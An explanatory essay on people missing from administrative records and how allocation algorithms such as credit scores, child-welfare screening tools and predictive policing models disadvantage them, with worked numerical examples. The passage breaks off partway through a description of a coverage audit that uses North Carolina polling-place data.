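# People missing from administrative records and the algorithms that allocate by those records

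## Who is missing from administrative records, and why

Administrative records are the data an organisation keeps to run a programme, such as tax returns, benefit files and health claims. Governments collect them, in the words of the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), "as a necessary step in the administration of governmental programs". Statisticians have for decades also used these records to describe the population. More recently, agencies have begun to use them to decide who gets money, housing, care or a visit from an inspector.

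An allocator is a rule or trained model that distributes money, places, services or scrutiny among people or areas. Many allocators are risk models, programs that learn which details went together with a bad outcome in past cases and then score new cases by how likely that outcome is. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) lists uses in child welfare, tax audits, welfare fraud detection, homelessness services and health care. Administrative records suit these models because the agency already has them, they cover far more people than a survey could, and they contain outcomes as well as personal details.

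No agency can observe a child's risk of future maltreatment, so developers train the model to predict something recorded in the files. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) gives the usual substitutes as whether somebody will report the child again or whether the child will enter foster care within two years. A child absent from the files is therefore missing from both the examples the model learns from and the cases it scores.

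A programme's records cover the people it has dealt with, who are seldom exactly the people it should deal with. The coverage gap is the difference between the people a set of records should contain and those it does contain. An unrecorded person is someone an allocator should serve but who has no entry in the records it uses.

### No entry, a thin entry, a false zero

A person is most obviously missing from administrative records when they have no entry. They can also be missing when their entry has too little information to use, or when it looks complete but shows a zero because an event went unrecorded.

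American credit files, which private bureaus keep and lenders' scoring models use, show how common the first two conditions are. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), written for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimated that 2.7% of US adults, about 7.0 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. A further 9.8%, more than three times as many, had a record that a common scoring model could not score. For 5.9% of adults, the record showed no recent activity, and for 3.9% it held too few accounts or too short a payment history. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025), Catherine Tucker's policy proposal for the Hamilton Project, treats this as a failure distinct from bias, in which a system may produce no meaningful prediction about a person because data are missing, fragmented or out of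 date.

The line between having no credit record and having an unscored one is less firm than the percentages suggest. The bureau first estimated that 11.0% of adults, or 25.9 million people, had no record in 2010. It later corrected this to 5.8%, or 13.5 million, mainly because the original sample had left out files containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people affected moved from "no record" to "unscored", so they still had no score for lenders to use, and the share of adults with a score hardly changed. The correction matters a good deal to anyone trying to help them, because people who already have a thin file need a better one but do not first have to be found.

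An under-reported field is harder to spot. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of doctor's visits. US public agencies often hold the medical claims of people on public insurance (Medicaid for people on low incomes, Medicare mostly for the old) but not those of the privately insured. Suppose two people each saw a doctor ten times last year, one on Medicaid and the other with private insurance. The agency's file shows 10 visits for the first and 0 for the second, the same as for a neighbour who never went. The file holds *x* = *z* × *ξ*, where *z* is the true number of visits and *ξ* is 1 if the agency receives the claims and 0 if it does not. Standard methods for missing data rely on knowing which values are missing, but here *ξ* is unknown.

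In this example, the gaps are in the records of better-off people. Whether a gap harms someone depends on what the algorithm allocates. A false zero may keep a patient off a care programme, but it may also spare a parent a visit from child protection.

### How people drop out

Many people are first left out of records at birth. In Madagascar about 6 million adults have no birth certificate, according to the Global Financing Facility's *No Longer Invisible*, and a 2026 law now lets the state issue certificates at scale. Lacking one document tends to prevent people from getting the next. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* found that at least 90 of 175 countries require everyone to show a birth certificate when registering for national identification, though at least 60 offer an alternative to people without the usual papers. Among adults without identification in low-income countries, 46%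 said the required documents were a reason they had none, 44% named the distance to a registration point and 40% the cost. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* reports that about 41% of adults without identification say they cannot buy a SIM card, so many people missing from the civil register will also be missing from phone companies' records.

People with all their papers in order can still lack a fixed or recognised address. In 2020, the US Census Bureau used tax, Medicare and other files to count some households that had not answered, but only if their homes were on its master list of addresses. A family in an unlisted garage conversion might file a tax return every year and still not be counted this way. Rural homes pose a milder version of the problem. *Who is missing from administrative data?*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, notes that an earlier attempt to match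 census entries to federal files worked better in places with city-style addresses.

Informal work keeps people out of tax and payroll files. If a household pays a cleaner in cash and neither side reports it, the tax office cannot use her wages to infer that she is poor or has just lost half her work. Thailand accepted workers' own claims in place of payroll records. Informal workers there could link a digital identity to a bank account or e-wallet and apply online for emergency cash, but this still left out anyone without the digital identity.

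Administrative records also miss people who have had no contact with services. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit, carried out in 2019 and 2020, of the risk model behind a national childhood alert system in a Latin American country. Officials presented the model's output as a child's risk of harm, but it estimated how close the child was to a particular administrative intervention. It therefore directed caseworkers to children who resembled those in earlier caseloads. A child the state has never dealt with has few records that could show such a resemblance. The model's reported accuracy was 0.94 on a measure of ranking where 1 is perfect. The auditors thought this figure was inflated because the great majority of children were never at risk and were easy to rank. A test on recorded children also cannot show how many unrecorded children the model misses.

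People who avoid the state often still have a record, but with information missing from it. Pearce, Borschmann and colleagues (2023) note in *Advancing cross-sectoral data linkage to understand and address the health impacts* that some patients withhold information because they fear stigma, worse treatment or legal consequences. Researchers have documented this among people with substance dependence and people living with HIV. Someone who survives an overdose at home and tells no doctor may have a long health record that doesn't mention it. Evidence about people who stay out of the records altogether is poorer. Pearce and colleagues report that two large reviews in *The Lancet* found almost no studies of migrants, asylum seekers or sex workers.

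Sometimes the information about a person exists but has not been joined up. Record linkage means deciding which entries in different lists refer to the same person, usually by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. When a match is missed, one person looks like two, each with part of a history. A false match merges two people into one record, so one of them disappears from the data. Credit bureaus hold "fragment files", pieces of a history that they have not matched to the consumer's main record. Kambara could not identify these directly, so discarded any record from December 2020 that had disappeared by December 2024. Lothian, Holmberg and Seyb (2017), in *Linking Administrative Data*, mention similar breaks in public files, such as hospitals that give one patient several numbers and pupils who get a new number when they change schools. They also warn that linking can compound the gaps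 in the original lists, because if one file under-covers women and another under-covers children, the linked file under-covers both.

Finally, administrators remove people by mistake. In 2025, a year after a pilot, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), expanded its use of Home Office travel data to find Child Benefit claimants who had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The rollout saved £60 million. HMRC also suspended the payments of more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

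The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother in Belfast whose benefit was stopped. She flew from Belfast to Italy for a short break and came home through Dublin. The UK does not check passports on the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return. She had a benefit file, but she lost her payments because a single journey was missing from another department's database.

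### Why a correct total proves little

One way to check how large the gaps are overall is to compare one list with another. A study of the 2010 US census found that 98.0% of the people the census had counted also appeared in other administrative data. Because this figure covers only people the census had counted, anyone missing from both sources does not lower it.

Comparing totals has a different weakness, which is that wrongful inclusions can offset omissions. An omission is a person whom the count missed or recorded incorrectly. A wrongful inclusion is an entry that should not be there, such as a duplicate or an entry for someone who died before the count. The net undercount is the true population minus the count, which equals omissions minus wrongful inclusions.

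In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, half live in a northern district and half in a southern one. Enumerators miss 100 people in the north and count 100 people twice in the south.

| | North | South | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Omissions | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrongful inclusions | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Count | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Net undercount | 100 | −100 | 0 |

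Suppose a town has 500 residents in the north and 500 in the south, and a census misses 100 people in the north and counts 100 in the south twice. The total is correct, so the net undercount is zero. If the government gives each district £100 per person counted, the north receives £40,000, or £80 per resident, and the south receives £60,000, or £120 per resident. If the people counted twice had also lived in the north, both district totals would have been correct and the funding would have been fair between districts. But 100 people would still have had no entry, and a programme that pays named individuals would have paid them nothing. Census takers in the United States have found both kinds of error in their own counts, so a small net undercount there doesn't prove that few people are missing.

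### The numbers worldwide

No one has a global count of people missing from the records that allocators use. The nearest figures are for legal identity. UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still 'invisible'* (December 2024) estimates that 150 million children under five have no registered birth. About 77% of children that age had their births registered, up from 75% in 2019.

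The World Bank's latest estimate, based on 2024 data released in 2025, is that more than 800 million people of all ages have no official proof of identity. The figure was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. Adding the UNICEF and World Bank numbers together would count children twice, because more than half of the 800 million are children whose births are unregistered, and the World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* takes its coverage of children from UNICEF's registration rates. Its adult estimates come mainly from survey answers.

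These totals measure one cause of coverage gaps, and a person can be included in them or left out for reasons that have little to do with any particular allocator. For example, a villager with no birth certificate may well be on a clinic's register, and the Belfast mother lost her benefit even though her identity was never in doubt.

Governments, statisticians and aid programmes can respond to missing records in three broad ways. Governments can complete the records by registering births, issuing documents and linking files across agencies until everyone has a usable entry. Statisticians can estimate how many people are missing, using the overlap between incomplete lists or the acquaintances of people they can reach, and correct the totals an allocator relies on. Programmes can stop requiring a record and help everyone in a place or age group, or whoever turns up and asks.

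## How an allocator turns a gap in the records into a loss for the people missing

An allocator usually has a fixed budget and something to make as large as possible, such as illnesses treated or evictions prevented. Let *R* be the set of people in its records, *a*ᵢ the amount that goes to person *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) the good which that amount does them. The allocator picks the amounts that

maximise Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), summed over everyone in *R*,

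without spending more than the budget. The programme exists to serve a larger population, *P*. As a sum over *P*, the same objective is to

maximise Σ *w*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), with *w*ᵢ = 1 for people in *R* and *w*ᵢ = 0 for everyone else.

An unrecorded person has a weight of zero because the original sum has no term for them, not because anyone chose that weight. The result is the same as if a legislature had voted that their welfare should count for nothing. A low weight would be much less severe, since someone with a weight of 0.1 can still come first if help would do them more than ten times as much good as it would do anyone else. With a weight of zero, no degree of need makes any difference. Money spent on an unrecorded person uses up budget and adds nothing to the sum, so the best allocation by this measure gives them none.

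Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, is a working allocator built on records. According to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, the system collects administrative data on households, uses the data to classify them by poverty, and uses the classifications to help decide who is eligible for welfare. In a system like this, *R* is the set of households that have a classification.

People with a weight of zero can still benefit. An unrecorded man may use a clinic that the allocator placed near him to serve his recorded neighbours.

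### Two districts

Suppose districts A and B have 1,000 residents each, and the government knows only about the recorded ones.

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded residents | 950 | 700 | 1,650 |
| Recorded and in need | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| Unrecorded residents | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Unrecorded and in need | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Everyone in need | 200 | 250 | 450 |

In A, a fifth of residents are in need, whether or not they have a record. In B, 21% of recorded residents and 33% of unrecorded residents are in need, as one might expect if informal work and missing papers both leave people unrecorded and keep them poor.

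The government shares out a grant of $1,000,000 by recorded population. A receives $575,758, or $576 per actual resident, and B receives $424,242, or $424 per resident. The ratio between the two payments is 1.36, the same as the ratio between the districts' coverage rates (95% in A and 70% in B). If the records had covered only 70% of people in both districts, each would have received $500 per resident. Sharing the money by recorded need hardly helps, because A would then get 56% of the grant although it has 44% of the people in need.

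Next, the government has one clinic to build and puts it where the records show more people in need. They show 190 in A and 150 in B, so the clinic goes to A, although A really has 200 and B has 250. B lost $76 per resident under the grant, but it loses the whole clinic because a clinic can't be divided.

Finally, the government has 200 places on a support programme and gives all of them to recorded people in need. According to the records, it has met 59% of need (200 of 340), but it has actually met 44% (200 of 450). If officials spread the places evenly over the names they have, A gets 112 and B gets 88, and the records show 59% of need met in both districts. The programme actually reaches 56% of the people in need in A and 35% in B. Equal coverage would bring these two figures closer, but it would not help the 110 unrecorded people in need, because none of them can get a place.

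### Why testing on held-out records cannot find the error

Developers normally test a model on held-out records, which they set aside before training, by comparing its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model for the two districts identifies need perfectly among recorded people. A random fifth of the records contains 330 people, about 68 of them in need, and the model finds them all, scoring 100% on the test. But among all 2,000 residents, it finds 340 of the 450 people in need, or 76%.

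The test fails because the training records and the held-out records both come from *R*, so the same people are missing from each. If *c* is the share of the population with a record, then

overall error = *c* × (error among recorded people) + (1 − *c*) × (error among unrecorded people).

A held-out test estimates only the error among recorded people. A larger test estimates it more precisely but gives no information about *c* or about the error among everyone else. The result would be the same whether all 350 unrecorded residents were in need or none were. Estimating either quantity requires information from outside the records.

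### When the record exists but shows a false zero

A person with a file has a weight of one, but the allocator's estimate of their need may still be wrong. An under-reported field may contain a zero instead of the true value, *z*. Akpinar and colleagues worked out how these false zeros affect predictions. They assumed that the true risk is a linear function of the true values, *y* = *α* + *βz*, and that each group has its own probability of being reported.

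Bias enters at two stages. First, false zeros in the training data distort the coefficients, the weights the model gives to each field. Then, when the agency scores a new person, that person's own file may contain a false zero. Correcting the coefficients does not remove the bias introduced at the scoring stage.

With a single field, and with true values that follow the same pattern in every group, the fitted coefficient is never larger in size than the true one. The formula in the proof simplifies to

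fitted coefficient = *β* × *σ*² / (*σ*² + (1 − *m*)*μ*²),

where *m* is the share of people whose values the agency receives, and *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the true values. As *m* falls, the coefficient shrinks.

Suppose each visit to a doctor truly adds 3 points to a person's risk score, people average 4 visits with a variance of 4, and the agency receives the claims of half of them. The fitted coefficient on visits falls from 3 to 1, and the fitted score becomes 10 + (recorded visits). Two people who each made six visits both have a true score of 18. The one on public insurance scores 16. The one on private insurance, whose file shows no visits, scores 10, the same as someone who made none and whose true score is 0. If the agency acts on every score above 15, it picks the publicly insured patient but not the privately insured one.

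Correcting the coefficient alone would make matters worse. With the true value of 3 and no constant, the privately insured patient's score would fall from 10 to 0. The distorted model at least gave people with no recorded visits some credit for visits missing from the records.

Most models use many fields. Akpinar and colleagues proved, under similar assumptions, that as false zeros become more common in one field, the model moves weight to correlated fields that are fully reported. They also found that when an agency acts only on the highest scores, the group with more false zeros is always under-selected if all the fields raise risk and tend to rise together. That group can be over-selected when two fields both signal high risk but rarely occur together, such as visits to a paediatrician and visits to an adult physician. The researchers thought this pattern was uncommon in practice.

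They then tried the usual remedies for missing data on public datasets. To have a known truth to compare with, they generated the outcomes from a formula fitted to real data and put in the false zeros themselves. None of the remedies worked reliably:

- **Dropping the field.** In census data on 195,665 Californians, women reported working 35.4 hours a week on average and men 40.1. A model predicting income without this field picked too many women as high earners.
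- **Filling in the gaps.** With nothing to mark the false zeros, an analyst has to replace the true ones too. In COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants, many people really had no earlier convictions. Filling in their zeros made the group with under-reported convictions look riskier than it was, so the model over-selected it.
- **Dropping every row with a zero.** This recovered the correct coefficients but widened the disparity, for the reason in the example above. The model no longer shifted weight to other fields, so it had nothing to fall back on when a new person's file held a false zero.

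Akpinar and colleagues proposed a remedy for each stage. For training, they replaced the usual measure of error, or loss, with

(1/*m*) × (loss on the file as it stands) − ((1 − *m*)/*m*) × (loss on the same file with the field set to zero),

which on average equals the loss on the true values. For scoring, they replaced each zero with the average true value among people whose file shows a zero. On the COMPAS data, the two steps together reduced the disparity considerably at no visible cost in accuracy.

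Both steps require *m*, which an agency rarely knows. The researchers estimated it from the data by assuming that false zeros occur at random within each group. If the people with the most visits were also the most likely to go unreported, the estimate would be wrong. An average is also a poor substitute for a person's own history. In the doctor's-visit example, the remedy raises the privately insured patient's score to about 12, which is still well short of 18 and below the agency's cut-off.

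The most realistic test used 39,365 birth records from a US county, with 51 fields for each birth. The researchers built a model to predict which children would enter foster care within three years. They trained it on the original data, and again after setting the behavioural-health fields to zero for the 72% of mothers who were not on Medicaid. When the model flagged fewer than 10% of families overall, the extra false zeros led it to flag Medicaid families about 10% more often. It also flagged more Black families, who were more often on Medicaid. Leaving out the behavioural-health fields altogether reversed the gap between Medicaid and other families, but led the model to flag Black families more often when it flagged fewer than about 7% of families overall.

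A 10% increase is modest, but the full effect may be larger because the original data probably already lacked many records of the privately insured mothers' treatment. The researchers modelled this test on Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hello Baby offers families voluntary support, so the families it selects too rarely may be the ones who lose. The county also has another model, whose high scores can lead to a visit from an investigator.

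### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County's child-welfare office began using its screening tool in August 2016, and the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as still in use. When somebody reports suspected neglect or abuse, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool uses the county's linked records about the people in the household to produce a score from 1 to 20. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 fields of administrative data (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The tool now estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

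The default is "investigate" when the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16. It is "do not investigate" when the score is 12 or below and all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override either default, and in an early study they overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. The county does not show the score to investigators and caseworkers, so it cannot sway their findings about the family.

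The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that the tool has data on families who use public services but not on those who pay for help privately. Suppose two mothers had treatment for addiction last year, one through a public programme and one at a private clinic, and a neighbour reports each of them for leaving a child alone. The first mother's treatment is in the county's files and may push her score into the range where investigation is the default. The second mother's file wrongly shows no treatment, which spares her an investigation but also means the county may overlook her child if the child is in danger.

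Eubanks (2018) inferred from a county statement that receiving public services raises the score for 55% of families. This only partly supports the objection, because the services would then leave the score unchanged or lower it for the other 45%. The figure also describes the effect of having a public record, whereas the objection is about private histories that leave none. The experiment on birth records is more direct evidence because it deliberately deleted such histories, although it used a different model.

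The county answered its critics with studies of racial disparities. In one, the gap between the rates at which screeners sent Black and White children's cases for investigation fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk referrals. The gap in removals among investigated families fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. A second study of the same tool, using another method, found a 32% reduction in the screening gap across all referrals of this type. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, found a 50% reduction.

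These are good results, and their direction is the same in three studies with different designs. But the studies compare Black and White children, while Eubanks's complaint is about poor and better-off families of any race. The first study also sorted referrals by the tool's own score, so a privately insured family whose history was missing from the records would have appeared as low-risk.

The county's stronger argument against simply switching the tool off is that screeners had the same blind spot before 2016, when they had to search the same county records by hand. They also dismissed one in four of the highest-risk cases and sent almost half of the lowest-risk ones for investigation. Screeners can notice some of the tool's mistakes. When a software fault displayed wrong scores during the first year, their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, presumably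 because they also had the caller's account and the family's file. Those sources would not help them notice a mistake caused by a treatment that appears in neither.

The outcome the tool predicts, a judge ordering a child's removal, also misses some children who are harmed. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) pointed out that a removal does not necessarily mean that anyone mistreated the child. Removal often depends on what a caseworker or a hospital employee decides to do. The agency learns the outcome only for the cases it chose to act on, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. If screeners wrongly dismissed a report in 2012 and nobody reported the child again, the training data would show a child who stayed safely at home, and a model that repeated the screeners' mistake would be scored as correct.

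### How service creates records and records attract service

An agency's past choices therefore shape the data it uses to make later ones. In the two-district example, the clinic went to A. Over the following year, the 50 unrecorded people in A register there, and A's records of need rise from 190 to 200. Anyone who then checks A's records will find them excellent. B has no clinic, and its records of need stay at 150. If next year's health budget follows recorded need, A's share rises from 56% to 57%.

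This loop soon stops, because A has nobody left to register. A loop can run much further when the records count events, since there is no limit to how many events an agency can add. Health records contain both people and events. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites a large study of laboratory tests in which information about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. A model trained on such data learns partly from doctors' decisions, and it has fewer decisions to learn from for patients who seldom get to see a doctor.

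Researchers first worked out the loop in detail for police patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models a single officer who covers two regions. Each day the officer chooses a region at random, weighted by the crimes recorded there so far, and then discovers crime at that region's true rate. The aim is for each region's share of the policing to match its share of the crime.

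Suppose region A has 55% of the crime and region B has 45%, and patrols start in those proportions. Patrols visit A more often and find more crime there on each visit, so A produces 60% of the new records (0.55 × 0.55 against 0.45 × 0.45). If each round of patrols follows the latest records, A will produce 65% of the next batch, and its share will keep rising towards 100%. The allocation moves away from the true split of crime because patrols can record crime only where they go.

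In an early demonstration with real records, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug arrests from Oakland, California, into a model of the kind that the company PredPol sold to police forces. The model would have concentrated patrols in neighbourhoods where ethnic minorities lived. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, summarises their article.

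PredPol replied that it did not use drug offences or arrests, and the makers of a rival product said that theirs relied on crimes reported by victims. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share of reports that come from victims and witnesses at around 80%, against about 6% from police at the scene. The vendors also argued that patrols deter crime, so more patrols need not mean more arrests. In a controlled trial in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in places with a temporary flare-up and by 24% in places with a lasting problem. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, which could hardly have started a runaway loop of arrests. Where patrols deter crime, reports can fall, and a model that relies on reports may even send the patrols elsewhere.

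### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Using victims' reports avoids the arrest loop, but a crime that the victim never reports is still missing from police records, however many officers are nearby. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested how much this matters when victims report crimes more often in some districts than in others.

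A 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, asked whether respondents had been victims of a crime that year and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, between 5% and 18% of people had been victims, and between 13% and 33% of victims had reported it. Usaquén had the highest share of victims, at 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13%. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported. For every 1,000 residents, Usaquén therefore had 180 victims and about 23 reports, while Kennedy had 130 victims and about 36 reports. A map of reports would show more crime in Kennedy, although Usaquén had more victims.

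The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these rates, keeping one dataset of all crimes and another of only reported crimes. They divided the city into one-kilometre squares and trained a model like PredPol's, in which each crime temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. Each day the model selected the 50 squares with the highest predicted crime as "hot spots" for patrols. They repeated the simulation 50 times.

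The model gave every district about the right number of hot spots when it was trained on all crimes, but when trained on reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20.4% of the right number and Kennedy 126.1%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, also needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each square, produced similar disparities, so the problem was in the data and not in one company's method.

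Because the crimes were simulated, the study shows what unequal reporting would do to such a system, not what happened in Bogotá. The simulation left out deterrence and any effect of patrols on reporting. It also assigned reporting rates by where crimes occurred, although the survey recorded where people lived.

Not all the districts that lost patrols were poor. Ciudad Bolívar has large slums, and its reporting rate was 17%, below the average of 22.7%. But Usaquén, the worst case, is among the richest districts in the city. The researchers suggested that it has more burglary and theft, which victims may consider less serious and so report less often. An agency that looked for under-reporting only in its poorest districts would have missed Usaquén.

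The researchers tried to correct for unreported crime by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because dividing by one rate scales up every square in a district equally and cannot show where the unreported crimes took place. A proper correction would need a separate reporting rate for each of several hundred squares, and no survey is large enough to supply them.

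Later work has not removed this obstacle. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose pattern of reports differs from that of otherwise similar areas. This could help an auditor decide where to look, but the paper warns that finding such a difference does not show how much crime is missing from the records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore using the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood, which it lists as a limitation, so the simulation could not reproduce the distortion found in Bogotá.

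Reporting rates also change over time. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. A force that wins people's trust may therefore record more crime without any rise in crime. To avoid mistaking more reporting for more crime, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policies for Bolivia, keeps separate totals for the crimes people suffer and the crimes they report, but real police forces have only the reports.

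Decision-makers may not use reporting rates even when they have exact ones. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, describes an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police, a rank that commonly assigns patrols. The captains could look up the number of reports and the reporting rate in each of two invented neighbourhoods, and earned money for correctly saying which had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a rate of 50% imply 200.

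The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime. When they had to adjust for reporting rates to get the answer, they were right 41% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. When looking at the reporting rates was optional and free, 37% of them did not look. In another version, one city began with higher reporting rates, and choosing a city raised its rate in the next round. In that version, 37% of the captains settled into a cycle of overestimating crime in the same city.

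The researchers also gave the captains advice from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates, but on average it did not improve their predictions. Captains who already made the adjustment followed the advice, and those who ignored reporting rates overrode it. Captains who used an on-screen calculator to work out the adjustment themselves no longer made the error.

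## The case for completing the records

If an allocator gives some people nothing because it has no record of them, the direct remedy is to find them and add them. Registering a person changes their weight from zero to one in the sum that the allocator maximises. Estimating how many people are missing cannot change any one person's weight. A good estimate might get district B a larger grant, but a programme with 200 places still could not offer one to a woman whose name it does not have.

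Suppose the government registers everybody in the two districts without changing the allocator or the budget. The records now show 200 people in need in A and 250 in B, so the clinic goes to B. The grant pays $500 per resident in both. The 200 places on the support programme reach 44% of the people in need in each district, instead of 56% in A and 35% in B.

But a partial effort can do harm. If a registration drive registers all 50 unrecorded people in A and none of the 300 in B, A's grant rises from $575,758 to $588,235 and B's falls by the same amount. Officials who want to complete the records therefore need a way to tell who is still missing and where.

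### Tucker's argument

In a 2023 paper, Catherine Tucker, an economist who has consulted for many technology companies, introduced the term "algorithmic exclusion" for cases where an algorithm cannot make a prediction about someone. She argued that the conditions behind social inequality also produce bad or missing data, so the people excluded are often already badly off.

In her 2025 proposal for the Hamilton Project, Tucker distinguishes exclusion from bias by when the data are missing. Most work on bias concerns the data used to train a model, but exclusion happens later, when the model lacks data about the person it is scoring. Tucker compares this to a car's GPS in a tunnel: the map may be perfect, but the system cannot locate the car.

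An audit that looks only at a model's outputs will miss the people the model could not score. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and its model can score 950 people in the first group and 700 in the second. The lender approves 60% of the scored applicants in each group and rejects everyone without a score. An auditor who compares approval rates among scored applicants will find no difference, but the lender has approved 57% of all applicants in the first group and 42% in the second.

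Tucker wants the law to require checks for this kind of exclusion. One US bill, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act, would have federal agencies report on what they do about "bias, discrimination, and other harms", and she would add exclusion to that list. She would also require "representation audits" to identify people who may lack the data a model needs, and would add similar checks to the European Union's AI Act. She expects this to cost little because firms would only have to document failures that already happen.

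Her proposal covers detection but doesn't recommend what to do next, and her main example shows why that step is harder. US credit files usually include mortgage payments but leave out rent. If a homeowner and a tenant each pay for their housing on time every month for ten years, the homeowner's file will show 120 payments and the tenant's will show none. Black households occupy 8% of owner-occupied homes and 19% of rented ones, so leaving out rent affects them disproportionately.

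Tucker suggests that when people ask a credit agency to explain its decision, the agency should tell them which data the algorithm lacked. That would be cheap, but adding rent payments to credit records would not be. One company charges tenants $5 a month to report their rent, and small landlords may find reporting too much trouble to set up. Even when rent is reported, credit bureaus don't have to include it and lenders don't have to consider it. A law that forced landlords to report might raise rents, and Tucker says nobody knows how much more accurate credit scores would become or whether racial gaps in them would shrink.

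Data scientists can sometimes impute a missing value, which means filling it in from an average or from the values of similar people, instead of collecting it. If a man's income is blank, an analyst can guess it from his occupation and neighbourhood. But if he has no row in the dataset, the analyst has no occupation or neighbourhood to guess from. Tucker adds that many commercial systems don't impute at all and return no prediction when data are missing.

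Imputation can sometimes create a whole record if something else indicates where a person is missing. *Comparing 2020 U.S. Census and Administrative Record Population and Housing Estimates* (Brown, 2021) reports that the 2020 US census used imputation for 0.93% of housing units. The Census Bureau could do this only because those units were on its address list, so it would still have missed a family in an unlisted home.

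### Which absences an auditor can see

Tucker argues that her rule would be easy to enforce because missing data are "by nature, observable". If a model requires an input and does not get it, a program can log the event. Whether this is true depends on how the person is missing.

| What has happened | What the system holds | Can an auditor find it there? |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant's file lacks their income | A blank field | Yes |
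| An applicant has no file | A failed search | Yes |
| A patient's treatment went unreported | A zero | No |
| An agency selects people from its own files, and someone has no file | Nothing | No |

Tucker's examples are mostly people who apply for something, such as a loan or a job. The application creates a trace, so her claim holds even if they have no file. It fails for a system like the childhood alert model in Latin America, because nobody searches for an unrecorded child, so there is no failed search to log.

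One of Tucker's examples doesn't fit her definition. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used a system called Tiberius to allocate vaccines with population figures from a national survey. She argues that such figures undercount renters and Black and Hispanic people. But a system that divides doses among areas can have a figure for every area and produce an allocation for each, so an auditor looking for missing inputs or outputs would find none, even when some of the figures are too low.

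A rule against missing outputs might also tempt firms to produce a poor score for everyone. Tucker recognises this risk and replies that auditors can at least analyse a poor score. That is doubtful when the score is based on a false zero, which is harder to find than a missing score.

Checking inputs is still worthwhile despite these limits. A lender could learn something useful at little cost by counting its unscored applicants by group. To check for the other absences, an auditor needs information from outside the system. Under its standards for adding administrative data to its main household survey, the Census Bureau considers how fully the data cover different places and groups (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

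### Checking one source against another

A coverage audit compares a dataset with a second source that recorded some of the same people or events in a different way. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) audits data from SafeGraph, a company that counted visits to more than six million places using location data from about 47 million phones. During the pandemic, US health officials and several city governments used these counts to plan their responses.

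SafeGraph had checked its own data and reported that they were "well-sampled across demographic categories". But it did not know who owned the phones. It estimated each phone's home neighbourhood from where the phone spent most nights, and assumed that the owners resembled the neighbourhood's residents. If phone owners in a mixed neighbourhood were mostly young and white, this method would not show it.

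Coston and colleagues needed a place where somebody had recorded both how many people came and who they were. They used polling stations. North Carolina's voter records for the 2018 general election listed who voted in person and gave or estimated each voter's age and race. The researchers matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places that were also in SafeGraph's data, and then proceeded as follows:

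1. For each polling place, they took the number of phones that SafeGraph counted on election day and subtracted the average for the day before and the day after, to remove ordinary visitors.
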